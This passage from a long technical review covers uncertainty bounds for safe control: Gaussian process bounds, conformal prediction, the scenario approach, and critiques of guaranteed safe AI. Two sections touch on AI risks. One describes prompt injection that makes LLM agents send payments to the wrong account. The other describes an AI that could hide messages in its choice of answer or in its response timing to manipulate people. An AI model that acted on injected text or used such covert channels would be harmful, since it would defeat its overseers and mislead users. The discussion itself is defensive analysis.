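|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β s(x) for every x, with probability at least 1 − ε.

The multiplier β is the sum of two parts. A computer can calculate the first from the data, the noise and ε. The second is B, a limit on the function's norm, which the engineer has to know in advance. The norm is a single number that grows as the function gets larger or changes more sharply than is typical for the kernel.

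Early versions of these bounds were so wide that engineers replaced β with a convenient constant such as 2 or 3, which voids the guarantee. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) derives tighter ones. With the right kernel and norm limit, β was between about 4 and 5, and the bounds held in all 10,000 simulated data sets for each of 50 functions. The paper also applies the bounds to a simulated spring with unknown friction. With bounds learned from 100 readings, the controller could safely use much more of the permitted range than with the crude limit known beforehand.

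The results were worse when the kernel assumed a smoother function than the true one. With ε set to one in 10,000, the bounds failed more often than that for 13 of the 50 functions. A version that allows for a wrong kernel held every time, but its bounds were about 95 units wide on average. Bounds that wide are vacuous, because under a standard kernel of this type, a function with a norm of 2, as in the paper's illustration, must stay between −2 and 2.

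### How often the shortcuts broke safety

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens when engineers guess the bounds in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trial and error, using Gaussian process bounds to avoid unsafe settings. People have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation, where a single unsafe trial can do damage. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of had used a shortcut in place of a valid bound.

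The experiments tested each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 generated functions, all with a norm of 10. Where the algorithm used a norm limit, ε was 1%.

| Basis for safety | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| Norm limit of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| Norm limit of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
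| Norm limit of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Limits on slope and noise | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem guarantees at most 1% for each function, not just on average. With the norm limit of 2.5, the average was 0.86%, but the worst function had more than thirteen times the guaranteed maximum. Someone tuning a particular machine is dealing with a single function and can't know whether it is a bad one.

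Overstating the norm is safe but soon makes the algorithm useless. When the norm was set to twice its correct value, about two-thirds of the runs could not start. An engineer would therefore have to estimate the norm to within a small factor, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical bound on it from realistic engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that conclusion.

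The last row of the table shows their alternative, which replaces the norm with a limit on the function's slope. Suppose a setting has a measured score of 1.0, the noise is at most 0.1, the slope is at most 2 and any score above 0.5 is safe. The true score is then at least 0.9, so every setting within a distance of 0.2 is safe. If the slope can reach 3, the score at that distance could be as low as 0.3.

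The alternative did very well in the test, but the researchers had computed each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%. An engineer with a real machine would have to guess that slope. Still, someone who knows a motor can say how much its speed could change when the voltage rises by one volt, while hardly anyone could state the norm of its response.

### Estimating the norm from data

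In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to obtain the norm from measurements. They generate many random functions that fit the data so far. The norm of each function is known, so they can choose a limit that nearly all the norms stay within. Applying their theorem with 99% probability and 99% confidence requires only about 660 random functions, and generating them takes computing time but no experiments. The method performed well in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum.

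The theorem holds only if the true function's norm is a draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The data don't ensure this. If the programmer's recipe tends to produce smooth functions and the real machine has a sharp resonance, the limit will be too low, and generating a million functions instead of 660 won't correct it.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains why a function's norm is so hard to bound from data. Of all the functions that fit a finite set of points, one has the smallest norm. The true function's norm is at least that large, and it could be far larger because the function can vary between the points in ways the data don't show. Finite data therefore give a lower bound on the norm, but safety needs an upper bound.

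They sample ever more densely and extrapolate. As the points get closer together, the norm of the fitted curve rises and levels off. For sufficiently smooth functions, theory describes how fast it levels off, so a computer can estimate its final value. This requires noise-free readings and the ability to sample safely anywhere, which are rarely possible on a real machine. The method suits cases where the unknown function is itself a slow computer program, such as a controller that solves a long calculation at every step, which engineers want to replace with a faster approximation.

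Other researchers have worked on tightening the bounds. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, compute the worst function consistent with the data, given limits on the norm and on the total energy of the noise. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026), extends tight bounds to functions with several outputs. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) covers more types of noise and, given plenty of data, outperformed the bound of Fiedler and colleagues on a safe-control test. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) makes the calculations practical for larger data sets, but it still needs a limit on the norm. These papers usefully improve what an engineer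 can derive from B, but they don't help with finding B.

### Which assumptions anyone can measure

Each of these methods derives one bound by assuming another. Some derive a limit on a parameter from an assumed limit on noise, and others derive a limit on prediction error from an assumed limit on a norm. Justifying the norm limit requires a further assumption, about random functions or extra smoothness, which also needs justifying. More data of the same kind can't end this regress, because any finite record fits infinitely many systems, including some that behave differently at the next step.

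Assuming one bound to derive another is still worthwhile if the assumed bound is easier to check, and a separate experiment can check some assumptions fairly easily. To measure a thermometer's error, the engineer can put it in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and record the readings. This would have exposed the sensor that read 0.1 °C too high. The ice test relies on physics that thousands of laboratories have confirmed, so the regress is harmless there. Part of the noise limit can even follow from the thermometer's design. A display that rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree adds an error of at most 0.05 °C.

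The engineer can also double an input and check that the response doubles, which tests whether the system is linear, but only over the range of inputs tried. Leaving the tank undisturbed for several days would reveal the slow return of heat from the insulation.

Limits on rare or extreme behaviour are harder to estimate. The steepest slope and the largest disturbance in the data show only that values at least that large can occur. For an upper limit, the engineer needs a physical reason, such as the tank's limit on heat flow. Measurement can support that reason, for instance by confirming the heater's maximum power, but it can't rule out other sources of heat.

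An assumed limit on the norm of an unknown function is the least satisfactory assumption, because no instrument measures the norm and few engineers have a sense of how large it is. Where a limit on the function's slope would also work, it seems the better choice, even if the resulting uncertainty bound is wider.

All these methods also assume that the system will keep behaving as it did during the experiments. If limescale builds up on the tank's heater over the following year, the data, though accurate when recorded, will no longer describe how the tank behaves.

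## Bounds from samples without a model: conformal prediction and the scenario approach

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, uses a predictor's past errors to compute a bound on the next error that holds with a chosen probability. Unlike system identification, it does not need a known limit on something such as noise or slope, and it works with any predictor and any noise distribution. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that past and future data could be reordered without changing their joint probability. This holds for independent readings from an unchanging process, but not for readings from a tank whose heater is slowly collecting limescale.

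### From past errors to a bound

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe as a holdout method. The engineer keeps back n data points that played no part in building the predictor, and then:

1. gives each point a score, usually the size of the predictor's error on it;
2. chooses α, the acceptable probability of a miss;
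3. sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

That score, q, is the bound. If the n old scores and the next one are exchangeable, then

P(next score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

To prove this, we rank the next score together with the n old ones. Exchangeability makes the next score equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places (ties can be broken at random). Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The next score is at most q whenever it lands in one of the lowest k places, which happens with probability k/(n+1), and this is at least 1 − α. The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictor is, so the guarantee still holds for a bad predictor, but the bounds are wide.

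In the tank example, the model predicts that the next departure will be 0.5x(t), so the error is the disturbance w(t). Suppose the engineer has 999 recorded disturbances and chooses α = 0.01. The bound is then the 990th smallest value of |w|, say 0.38. The next disturbance exceeds 0.38 with probability at most 1%, and the engineer should expect about ten exceedances in the next 1,000 steps.

A theorem supports this value of ε, but it does not guarantee that every disturbance will stay within the bound, as the proof about the tank requires. By the same ranking argument, the chance of 1,000 further steps with no exceedance is only about one in 1,000. The theorem also does not limit the size of an exceedance. A disturbance of 0.39, which would be harmless, and one of 5, which would be disastrous, each count as one miss. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies when a set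 that covers most of the probability is also close to the full set of states a system can reach. The answer depends on further conditions on the system's geometry, dynamics and probability density.

A smaller α needs more data. If (n+1)(1−α) is greater than n, the rule asks for a score above the largest one on record, and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 readings. At one reading every five minutes, the engineer would have to record the tank for nine and a half years, and the bound would be the largest disturbance in the record.

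Simulation can produce a million samples much faster. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), which states the same minimum, draws possible values for a robot's unknown parameters and computes how the robot would move with each. The resulting probability of safety depends on the assumed distribution of parameters, which somebody still has to justify.

### What an average can hide

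The 1% miss rate is an average over cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage, if they are right often enough for everyone else. Similarly, if somebody tops up the tank with cold water once every 200 steps, a bound that fails at every top-up and at no other time has a miss rate of 0.5%, which is within the promised 1%.

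An engineer would prefer a bound that holds with 99% probability in each particular situation. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that when situations vary continuously, as temperature does, no method can achieve this for every possible distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length in almost every situation. This is because the data contain almost no readings from exactly the situation at hand, and unless we assume smoothness, the system could behave quite differently there. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a mean or a median in each situation, so the problem isn't specific to conformal prediction.

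Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the bound hold with probability 1 − α on average within every group that makes up at least a share g of all cases. One crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method with αg in place of α. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this means using 99.5% intervals for every case. They proved that no method valid for all distributions can do essentially better than constructions of this kind. For the tank, 99% coverage in every group of at least 0.5% of steps would take 19,999 readings and produce a very wide bound.

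The engineer can avoid this problem by naming the groups in advance. If top-ups are calibrated separately, 99 recorded top-ups are enough for a 1% miss rate among them. Collecting those takes about as long as collecting 19,999 readings, but the bound for ordinary steps can stay narrow. However, this protects only the groups that somebody thought to name.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents built on language models. Such an agent acts through structured commands with several fields, for example to send an email or make a payment. An attacker can hide text in a web page or an email that makes the agent fill in the wrong bank account. A guard scores each field for signs of influence from untrusted text and blocks the field if the score is too high. The goal is to limit the share of fields that an attack has altered and the guard has let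 through.

Only about 12% of all fields set the recipient or the account, so a 1% limit on the share of all fields that are compromised could still allow about 8% of these to be compromised. In one benchmark, a guard with an overall limit of 10% let through every attacked field of this type and still met the limit, with a measured overall share of 2.9%. Calibrating each type of field separately, with a 1% limit, reduced the share for recipient and account fields to between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models.

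Those figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they come from a diagnostic score that could read the attacker's intended text, which a real guard wouldn't have. The guard also sharply reduced useful work. Agents scored between 9% and 15% on the benchmark's measure of it, compared with up to 43% under a looser guard that broke the limit. Data were scarcest for passwords and similar credentials, which are among the fields where a failure would matter most. They appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set. With 22 examples, the smallest limit the method can certify is 1/23, or about 4%, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool credentials with other risky fields.

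### Luck in the calibration data

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one, and it may have come from an unusually calm period. If the readings are independent, the true rate at which disturbances exceed the 990th smallest of the 999 readings has about a 7% chance of being above 1.5% and about a 0.5% chance of being above 2%.

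More data reduce this spread. *CompCPZ* (2026), which uses conformal prediction for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives a sufficient sample size. For the true coverage to lie within ρ of the target with confidence 1 − β, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ρ²).

Being 99% sure that coverage is within one percentage point of its target takes about 26,500 samples, and being 99% sure that it is within a tenth of a point takes about 2.6 million. These figures come from a formula that works for any target, so they can be higher than a particular target requires. For a target of 99%, around 66,000 samples would be enough for the tenth of a point, which is still 66 times as many as the engineer had.

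### Bounding a whole trajectory

A safety proof usually has to cover a whole run, so the bounds must hold at all steps simultaneously. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball while avoiding moving obstacles, states that its conformal guarantee holds only for each step separately. It also gives the standard remedy of dividing α by the number of steps. The chance of any miss during the run is then at most α, however the steps depend on one another. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 steps of the tank, the α for each step must be 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 readings.

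The engineer could instead treat a whole run as one data point and score it by its largest disturbance. Then 99 recorded runs are enough for a bound that holds throughout the next run with 99% probability. This takes about the same amount of data, but only the runs have to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. That suits the tank better, because a hot afternoon affects many consecutive steps. If the bound is at most 0.5, the earlier proof applies to the whole run, with ε = 1%.

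### The scenario approach

So far the engineer has fixed the design and then measured its errors, but the scenario approach uses the samples to choose the design. The engineer draws N samples of whatever is uncertain and, among the designs that would have been safe for all of them, finds the one that best meets the objective. *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) presents this as a way to solve design problems with infinitely many constraints by sampling some of them.

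Of course, a design that fits N samples may fail on the next one. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out how likely this is. Their theorem covers convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Let d be the number of quantities the engineer can choose. The probability of drawing samples so unlucky that the chosen design fails in more than a share ε of new cases is at most

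β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. This is the probability of getting fewer than d failures in N independent trials if each fails with probability ε.

The theorem holds because only a few of the samples determine the solution. In a convex problem with d adjustable quantities, there are at most d such samples, and removing any of the others would leave the solution unchanged. The design can fail on a new sample only if that sample would have been one of these few had it been included. Since any of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the new one, the average chance of failure is at most d/(N+1). This reasoning is clearly similar to the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) works out the connection between the two methods.

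One of Campi and Garatti's examples takes 1,650 points scattered on a page and finds the narrowest straight strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. The strip has a slope, a height and a width, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives β of about one in 100,000, which means 99.999% confidence that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from. The best earlier formula gave a lower bound of minus 47 on that confidence, which is uninformative because confidence can't be negative. The new formula is exact for some problems, including this one, so it cannot be improved.

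For the tank, suppose the engineer wants the cheapest plan for the next ten heater settings, so that d = 10, and each sample is a recorded ten-step sequence of disturbances. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes this kind of use, in which each scenario is a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning period. Keeping β at one in 100,000, the numbers from Campi and Garatti are:

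| Share of new sequences on which the plan may fail | Sequences needed | Recording time at five minutes a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,942 | 102 days |
| 0.1% | 29,513 | 2.8 years |

The number of sequences required grows in proportion to 1/ε, so an ε of one in a million would take about 29.5 million sequences, or 2,800 years. As in system identification, raising confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering ε. Lowering β from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion takes only about 50% more samples.

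The formula can also account for an unlucky calibration set. Suppose the bound is the only quantity to be chosen, so d = 1, and the engineer sets it to the largest of the 999 recorded disturbances. Then β = 0.99⁹⁹⁹, and the engineer can be about 99.996% confident that fewer than 1% of future disturbances will exceed the bound.

The scenario approach is better suited to certifying a small controller than to designing an AI system. A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and the required number of samples N grows with d/ε, so N would be impractically large. The theorem also assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network isn't one. The samples must also come from the conditions the system will meet. Campi and Garatti note that the probability in their theorem is sometimes the real one and sometimes only reflects how much the designer cares about each case. In the second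 case, a 99% guarantee means that the design handles 99% of cases as the designer weighted them, not that it will work 99% of the time.

### Robots near people

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that steers a robot among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and conformal prediction puts a circle around each predicted position. The controller plans a path that keeps a safe distance from every circle, makes the first move and then plans again. To cover a whole trip, the researchers divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps.

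In a simulation with three pedestrians, the circles contained the pedestrians for the whole trip in 498 of 500 tests, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%. Dividing α among the steps is conservative, which probably explains most of the difference. In a driving simulator, a car crossing a busy junction came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs.

The driving test departed from the theorem in several ways. A run lasted 60 steps, but the researchers calibrated for only 30 because, with just 1,500 recorded trajectories, calibrating for 60 would have required each circle to be as large as the largest recorded error. For each look-ahead time, they used the smallest radius they had computed instead of the one for the current step. They also let the controller relax the safety constraint when it could find no other plan. One violation in 100 is therefore encouraging evidence about this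 controller, but not about the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the car's movements don't affect how people walk.

A 5% chance of failure per trip is far too high for industry. Standards for robots that work beside people commonly call for fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, aim at that figure. Their system watches a person through cameras, predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next ten time steps and draws a conformal sphere around each. The robot carries out a movement only if it could come to a stop without entering the space the person might occupy. They calibrated each sphere at 99.99% and compared the results with several alternatives:

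| How the system bounds the person's movement | Median volume of a set | Joint positions outside their set | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assumption: any body part may move at 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0.0005% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, each joint and time step separately | 0.090 m³ | 0.016% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, all joints and time steps together | 0.413 m³ | 0.0001% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
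| No calibration: errors assumed to be normally distributed | 0.011 m³ | 0.68% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Without calibration, the network's own uncertainty estimates, read as a normal distribution, missed 68 times as often as they should have. Conformal calibration for each joint gave far smaller sets than the standard assumption, so the robot has to stop less often.

The measured miss rate was 0.016%, above the promised 0.01%. The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, and people move differently, so the two sets were not exchangeable. Thumm and colleagues also removed test movements faster than 2 metres per second, which are the ones a robot is most likely to fail to predict.

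The last column depends on much more than conformal prediction. In about 1.3% of predictions, at least one joint was outside its sphere. To find out how often these failures would lead to a collision, the researchers replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four of the replays ended in dangerous contact. The simulated person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. For someone in its path the whole hour, the risk could be about 26 times higher. The researchers state that the figure holds for their test distribution and is necessary but not sufficient for certification.

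A guarantee can also be about the wrong quantity. Thumm and colleagues cite earlier work that calibrated its predictions in a neural network's internal representation of movement. That work aimed for 95% coverage but reported 79.3% for actual body positions.

### When the data are not exchangeable

Barber and colleagues showed in 2022 how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when exchangeability fails. They use the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the scores in their true order and the same scores with the i-th and the next one swapped. Then

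P(next score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n+1).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change their joint distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the result reduces to the original theorem. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a version of the result by making the swaps one at a time and showing that the i-th swap changes the probability of a miss by at most dᵢ.

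The loss is added to α, so the larger term dominates, as with δ + ε. If the loss is 0.1%, a guaranteed miss rate of at most one in a million weakens to about one in 1,000. Barber and colleagues point out this weakness and offer a bound in which the loss multiplies α instead, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the data violate exchangeability.

Gradual drift shows how strict the requirement is, because a smaller α requires a longer record, which gives the tank more time to change. Suppose the tank's disturbances are independent, but limescale changes their distribution by a total variation distance of at most r per step. The loss is then at most nr. With 999 readings and r of one in a million, that is about 0.1%, which hardly matters. For an α of one in a million, the engineer needs 999,999 readings, and r would have to be at most one in a trillion to keep the bound on the loss below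 α.

Giving old readings less weight helps with the drift. Barber and colleagues tested this on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much power moved between two states. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2% coverage against a 90% target, with most of the misses in a long stretch when the flow was noisier than before. When the researchers shuffled the data, which makes them exchangeable, coverage rose to 89.9%. With the data in their original order, reducing each reading's weight by 1% per step of age gave 89.0% coverage. But this weighting leaves the equivalent of only about 100 readings, so it can't support an α below 1%.

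*Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a controller that learns while it runs, and calls exchangeability a strong assumption for data from such a controller. Its bounds missed too often early in the experiments and improved as data came in. The remedy was to train the first model on more data beforehand. Other methods adjust the bound whenever misses become too common. A bound that becomes reliable only later is of little help for a system that might not survive its first serious failure.

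To use the 2022 theorem in a safety guarantee, someone would have to know the distances dᵢ, and it is hard to see who could. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the distributions' densities, and instead estimates the loss of coverage from inputs collected under the new conditions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with a distance that is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older formula allows coverage to fall by 200 percentage points, and so guarantees nothing, while the new one still supports 90% coverage. Both papers improve on the 2022 theorem, but their methods still require knowledge of the conditions the system will face, and a developer has to state the guarantee before the system faces them.

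Barber and colleagues reply that users need only qualitative knowledge. Someone who believes that a process drifts slowly can give recent data more weight without knowing the rate. This is reasonable advice for choosing the weights, but it doesn't produce the number that a guarantee with a stated ε needs. Barber and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone could tell from the data alone that coverage is likely to hold.

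Rahman and colleagues sensibly call a result a certificate only if the data are exchangeable or they have recalibrated under the new conditions. Otherwise, they report only what they measured. An engineer with a tank can go further and limit the drift by descaling the heater every month and checking the thermometer in ice. Nobody can limit drift this way in the hidden instructions that attackers write for AI agents, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. An AI that chooses its own actions can also take itself into situations unlike any in the calibration data.

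## The case that useful bounds cannot be had for open environments

An AI system's environment is open when nobody can list in advance everything in it that matters. Attackers who change their methods make an environment open, and so do human bodies and minds. Several critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that no source, whether experts, physics, priors or data, can supply a useful bound for such an environment.

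The tank shows what they think is missing. A useful bound on its disturbance has to satisfy

largest disturbance that will ever occur ≤ bound ≤ 0.5,

because the proof fails above 0.5. A bound below this range is unsound, and one above it is too loose to prove that the tank is safe. If the range is empty, the tank really can overheat, and the missing proof is a useful warning. The critics worry more about the case where the range isn't empty but nobody knows where it begins. An engineer who guesses low then gets a worthless proof, and one who plays safe gets no proof at all.

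### The critics' arguments

Andrew Dickson set out the objection in a 2024 essay, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified software on its lander but proved nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

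Smith made the general point about models in 1985. Dickson added that the AI threats people fear most involve human bodies and minds, for which nobody has the equations or the starting data. Defenders replied that guaranteed safe AI permits some probability of harm. Dickson answered that a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably need a model almost as detailed as a near-certain guarantee would. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since conformal prediction can give a 99% bound from 99 recorded runs without any detailed model. But that bound depends on the next run being like the earlier ones, and an attacker can deliberately make it different.

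Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs, and likes formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the safety problem remains after adding a world model and a specification, which have only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Some of reality is also unknown as well as complicated. For example, biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and have little idea what it does.

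Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and explained why in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a list of projects that came out of 2024 discussions between Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro. One exercise proposed in those comments is to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies gene drives and biosecurity. This is hard because research on preventing a pandemic can use the same materials and methods as an attempt to start one.

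In a comment that Ammann's essay quotes, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich says that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would need "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. That requirement is stronger than necessary, since the proof about the tank needs only an outer limit on the disturbance, and the limit can be generous. But even a generous limit has to include whatever the engineer hasn't thought of, so a weaker version of Dietterich's objection still holds.

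### Two ways for a bound to be vacuous

Some bounds are vacuous only because of the method used to calculate them. Interval arithmetic, a common method in verification, replaces each number with a range that must contain it. The value of x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest version of interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two x's as though they could differ.

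The tank's equation can produce the same error. An engineer could write it as

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5x(t) + w(t).

If the method treats the two x's as independent, its limit on |x| is 0.4 after one step, 1.0 after two, 1.9 after three and about 45 after ten. The true limit is 0.8. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* warns that bounds of this kind "blow up massively" for the computations inside a large language model.

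Rewriting x − 0.5x as 0.5x solves the problem for the tank, and AI provers are increasingly good at finding such simplifications. But simplifying can't narrow a range that is wide because nobody knows what will happen, so better provers would resolve only part of the critics' complaint.

### Can a virus enter a human cell?

The dispute over DNA screening is a test of whether a cautious model can avoid the dilemma. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require a physical simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

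Ammann replies that this would be necessary only for a precise answer, such as how many times an infected person will cough. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, it would be enough to run Ammann's check of its proteins against those on human cells. That check covers a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius.

This is a much smaller task, but the number of protein pairs makes it hard to be both cautious and useful. Suppose a virus makes 20 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein. That gives 60,000 pairs. If the simulation wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, it will block 99.8% of harmless viruses. To block only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one pair in six million. The designers could reach that rate by requiring stronger evidence before the simulation flags a pair, but it would be more likely to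 miss a dangerous pair, and one missed pair is enough to let a dangerous virus through.

Ammann's essay proposes a way to allow some useful gene therapies that even a perfect simulation would block. Scientists would build a library of antibodies, one for each protein that might help a virus enter a cell. Synthesis machines would reject a sequence only if no antibody could neutralise its protein. Clinics could make the antibodies on the spot, and a system would monitor genetic material collected from the environment for threats.

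The essay admits that this is too hard at present. The approach would also change the guarantee from a claim that the virus cannot enter a cell to a claim that, if it does, people will notice it, make the right antibody and deliver it in time. That claim depends on hospitals, supply chains and governments, which are harder to bound than a patch of membrane. Ammann has a good answer to Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation, but the more useful sequences the scheme permits, the more it relies on models of people.

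Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that nobody was proposing to do that automatically, because a biosafety board would write the gatekeeper's list of permitted sequences. The board would then have to decide the open-ended question of which sequences are safe.

### How many bits can an AI safely send a person?

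Human psychology is harder to bound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is about AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they are capable enough to model and exploit the people they talk to. A reader asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

The essay's closest answer limits how much the AI can choose. An AI could hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions. If a proof shows that a problem has only one correct solution, the AI can either give it or decline, and so chooses between two outputs. In general, if k answers would pass the verifier, each use lets the AI send at most

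log₂(k + 1) bits,

where the extra 1 is for declining. With one acceptable answer this is 1 bit, and with 1,023 it is 10 bits.

Another commenter inferred that this proposal assumes people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits, so they may consult the AI only until it has sent that many. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so an AI that sends one bit per use would need about 2,000 uses to freely choose the content of a short email.

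The commenter also listed weaknesses. The AI could send extra information through the time or energy it takes to answer. If it can choose among 1,023 distinguishable delays, a supposed one-bit channel carries 10 bits. Engineers can fix that leak by releasing every answer at a set time, but they have to think of the other leaks too. A thousand bits in a minute may also be more dangerous than a thousand bits over a year. Nobody knows a safe value of N. Experiments on volunteers could show that some value is too high, but even if no volunteer is harmed, a cleverer message of the same length might still do harm.

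The limit also covers only the AI's choice of answer, not the answer's effects. The only correct answer to a chemistry problem might be a recipe for a poison, which would be just as dangerous if the AI had no choice about it. The specification has to rule out such answers separately.

The restriction's biggest drawback is lost usefulness. Some problems in mathematics and engineering have one provably correct answer, but advice, teaching and negotiation don't. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would fit the restriction, and the essay gives no estimate. The critics' dilemma seems to hold here, because a small N might well be safe but would rule out ordinary conversation, and there is no evidence that an N large enough for conversation would be safe.

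Some researchers apply formal methods to chatbots. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at a programming-languages conference, presents methods that certify "catastrophic conversational risks" and give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such a certificate could be valuable, but limiting how often a chatbot gives a dangerous reply is a different task from limiting what people do after reading an apparently harmless one. Only the second task requires a model of psychology.

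### Short horizons

Dickson concedes that proofs might cover rough approximations of the world for short periods. Ammann thinks short periods could be enough, because a system can be designed to stop or switch to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it for another period. Ammann's main example is black-box simplex, a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier checks only that the backup could still recover after the advanced controller's next move.

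Suppose the tank's usual controller, which halves the departure at each step, serves as the backup. With |w| ≤ 0.4, it can keep the tank safe from any starting point with |x| ≤ 1, because the next departure is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. An advanced controller may then take any action that would bring the departure to at most 0.6 before the disturbance is added. The disturbance can raise the departure to at most 1.0, and the backup can recover from there. Checking one step at a time therefore keeps the tank safe indefinitely, even if nobody understands the advanced controller.

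This is a strong answer to the complaint that short guarantees are useless, but the design still needs the bound on w. If the disturbance can reach 0.6, an advanced controller that aims for 0.6 can take x to 1.2 in one step. The design also works only if harm appears quickly and can be reversed. A tank suits it well, but no backup controller can recall a virus that has left the laboratory, and a person might act on bad advice months later.

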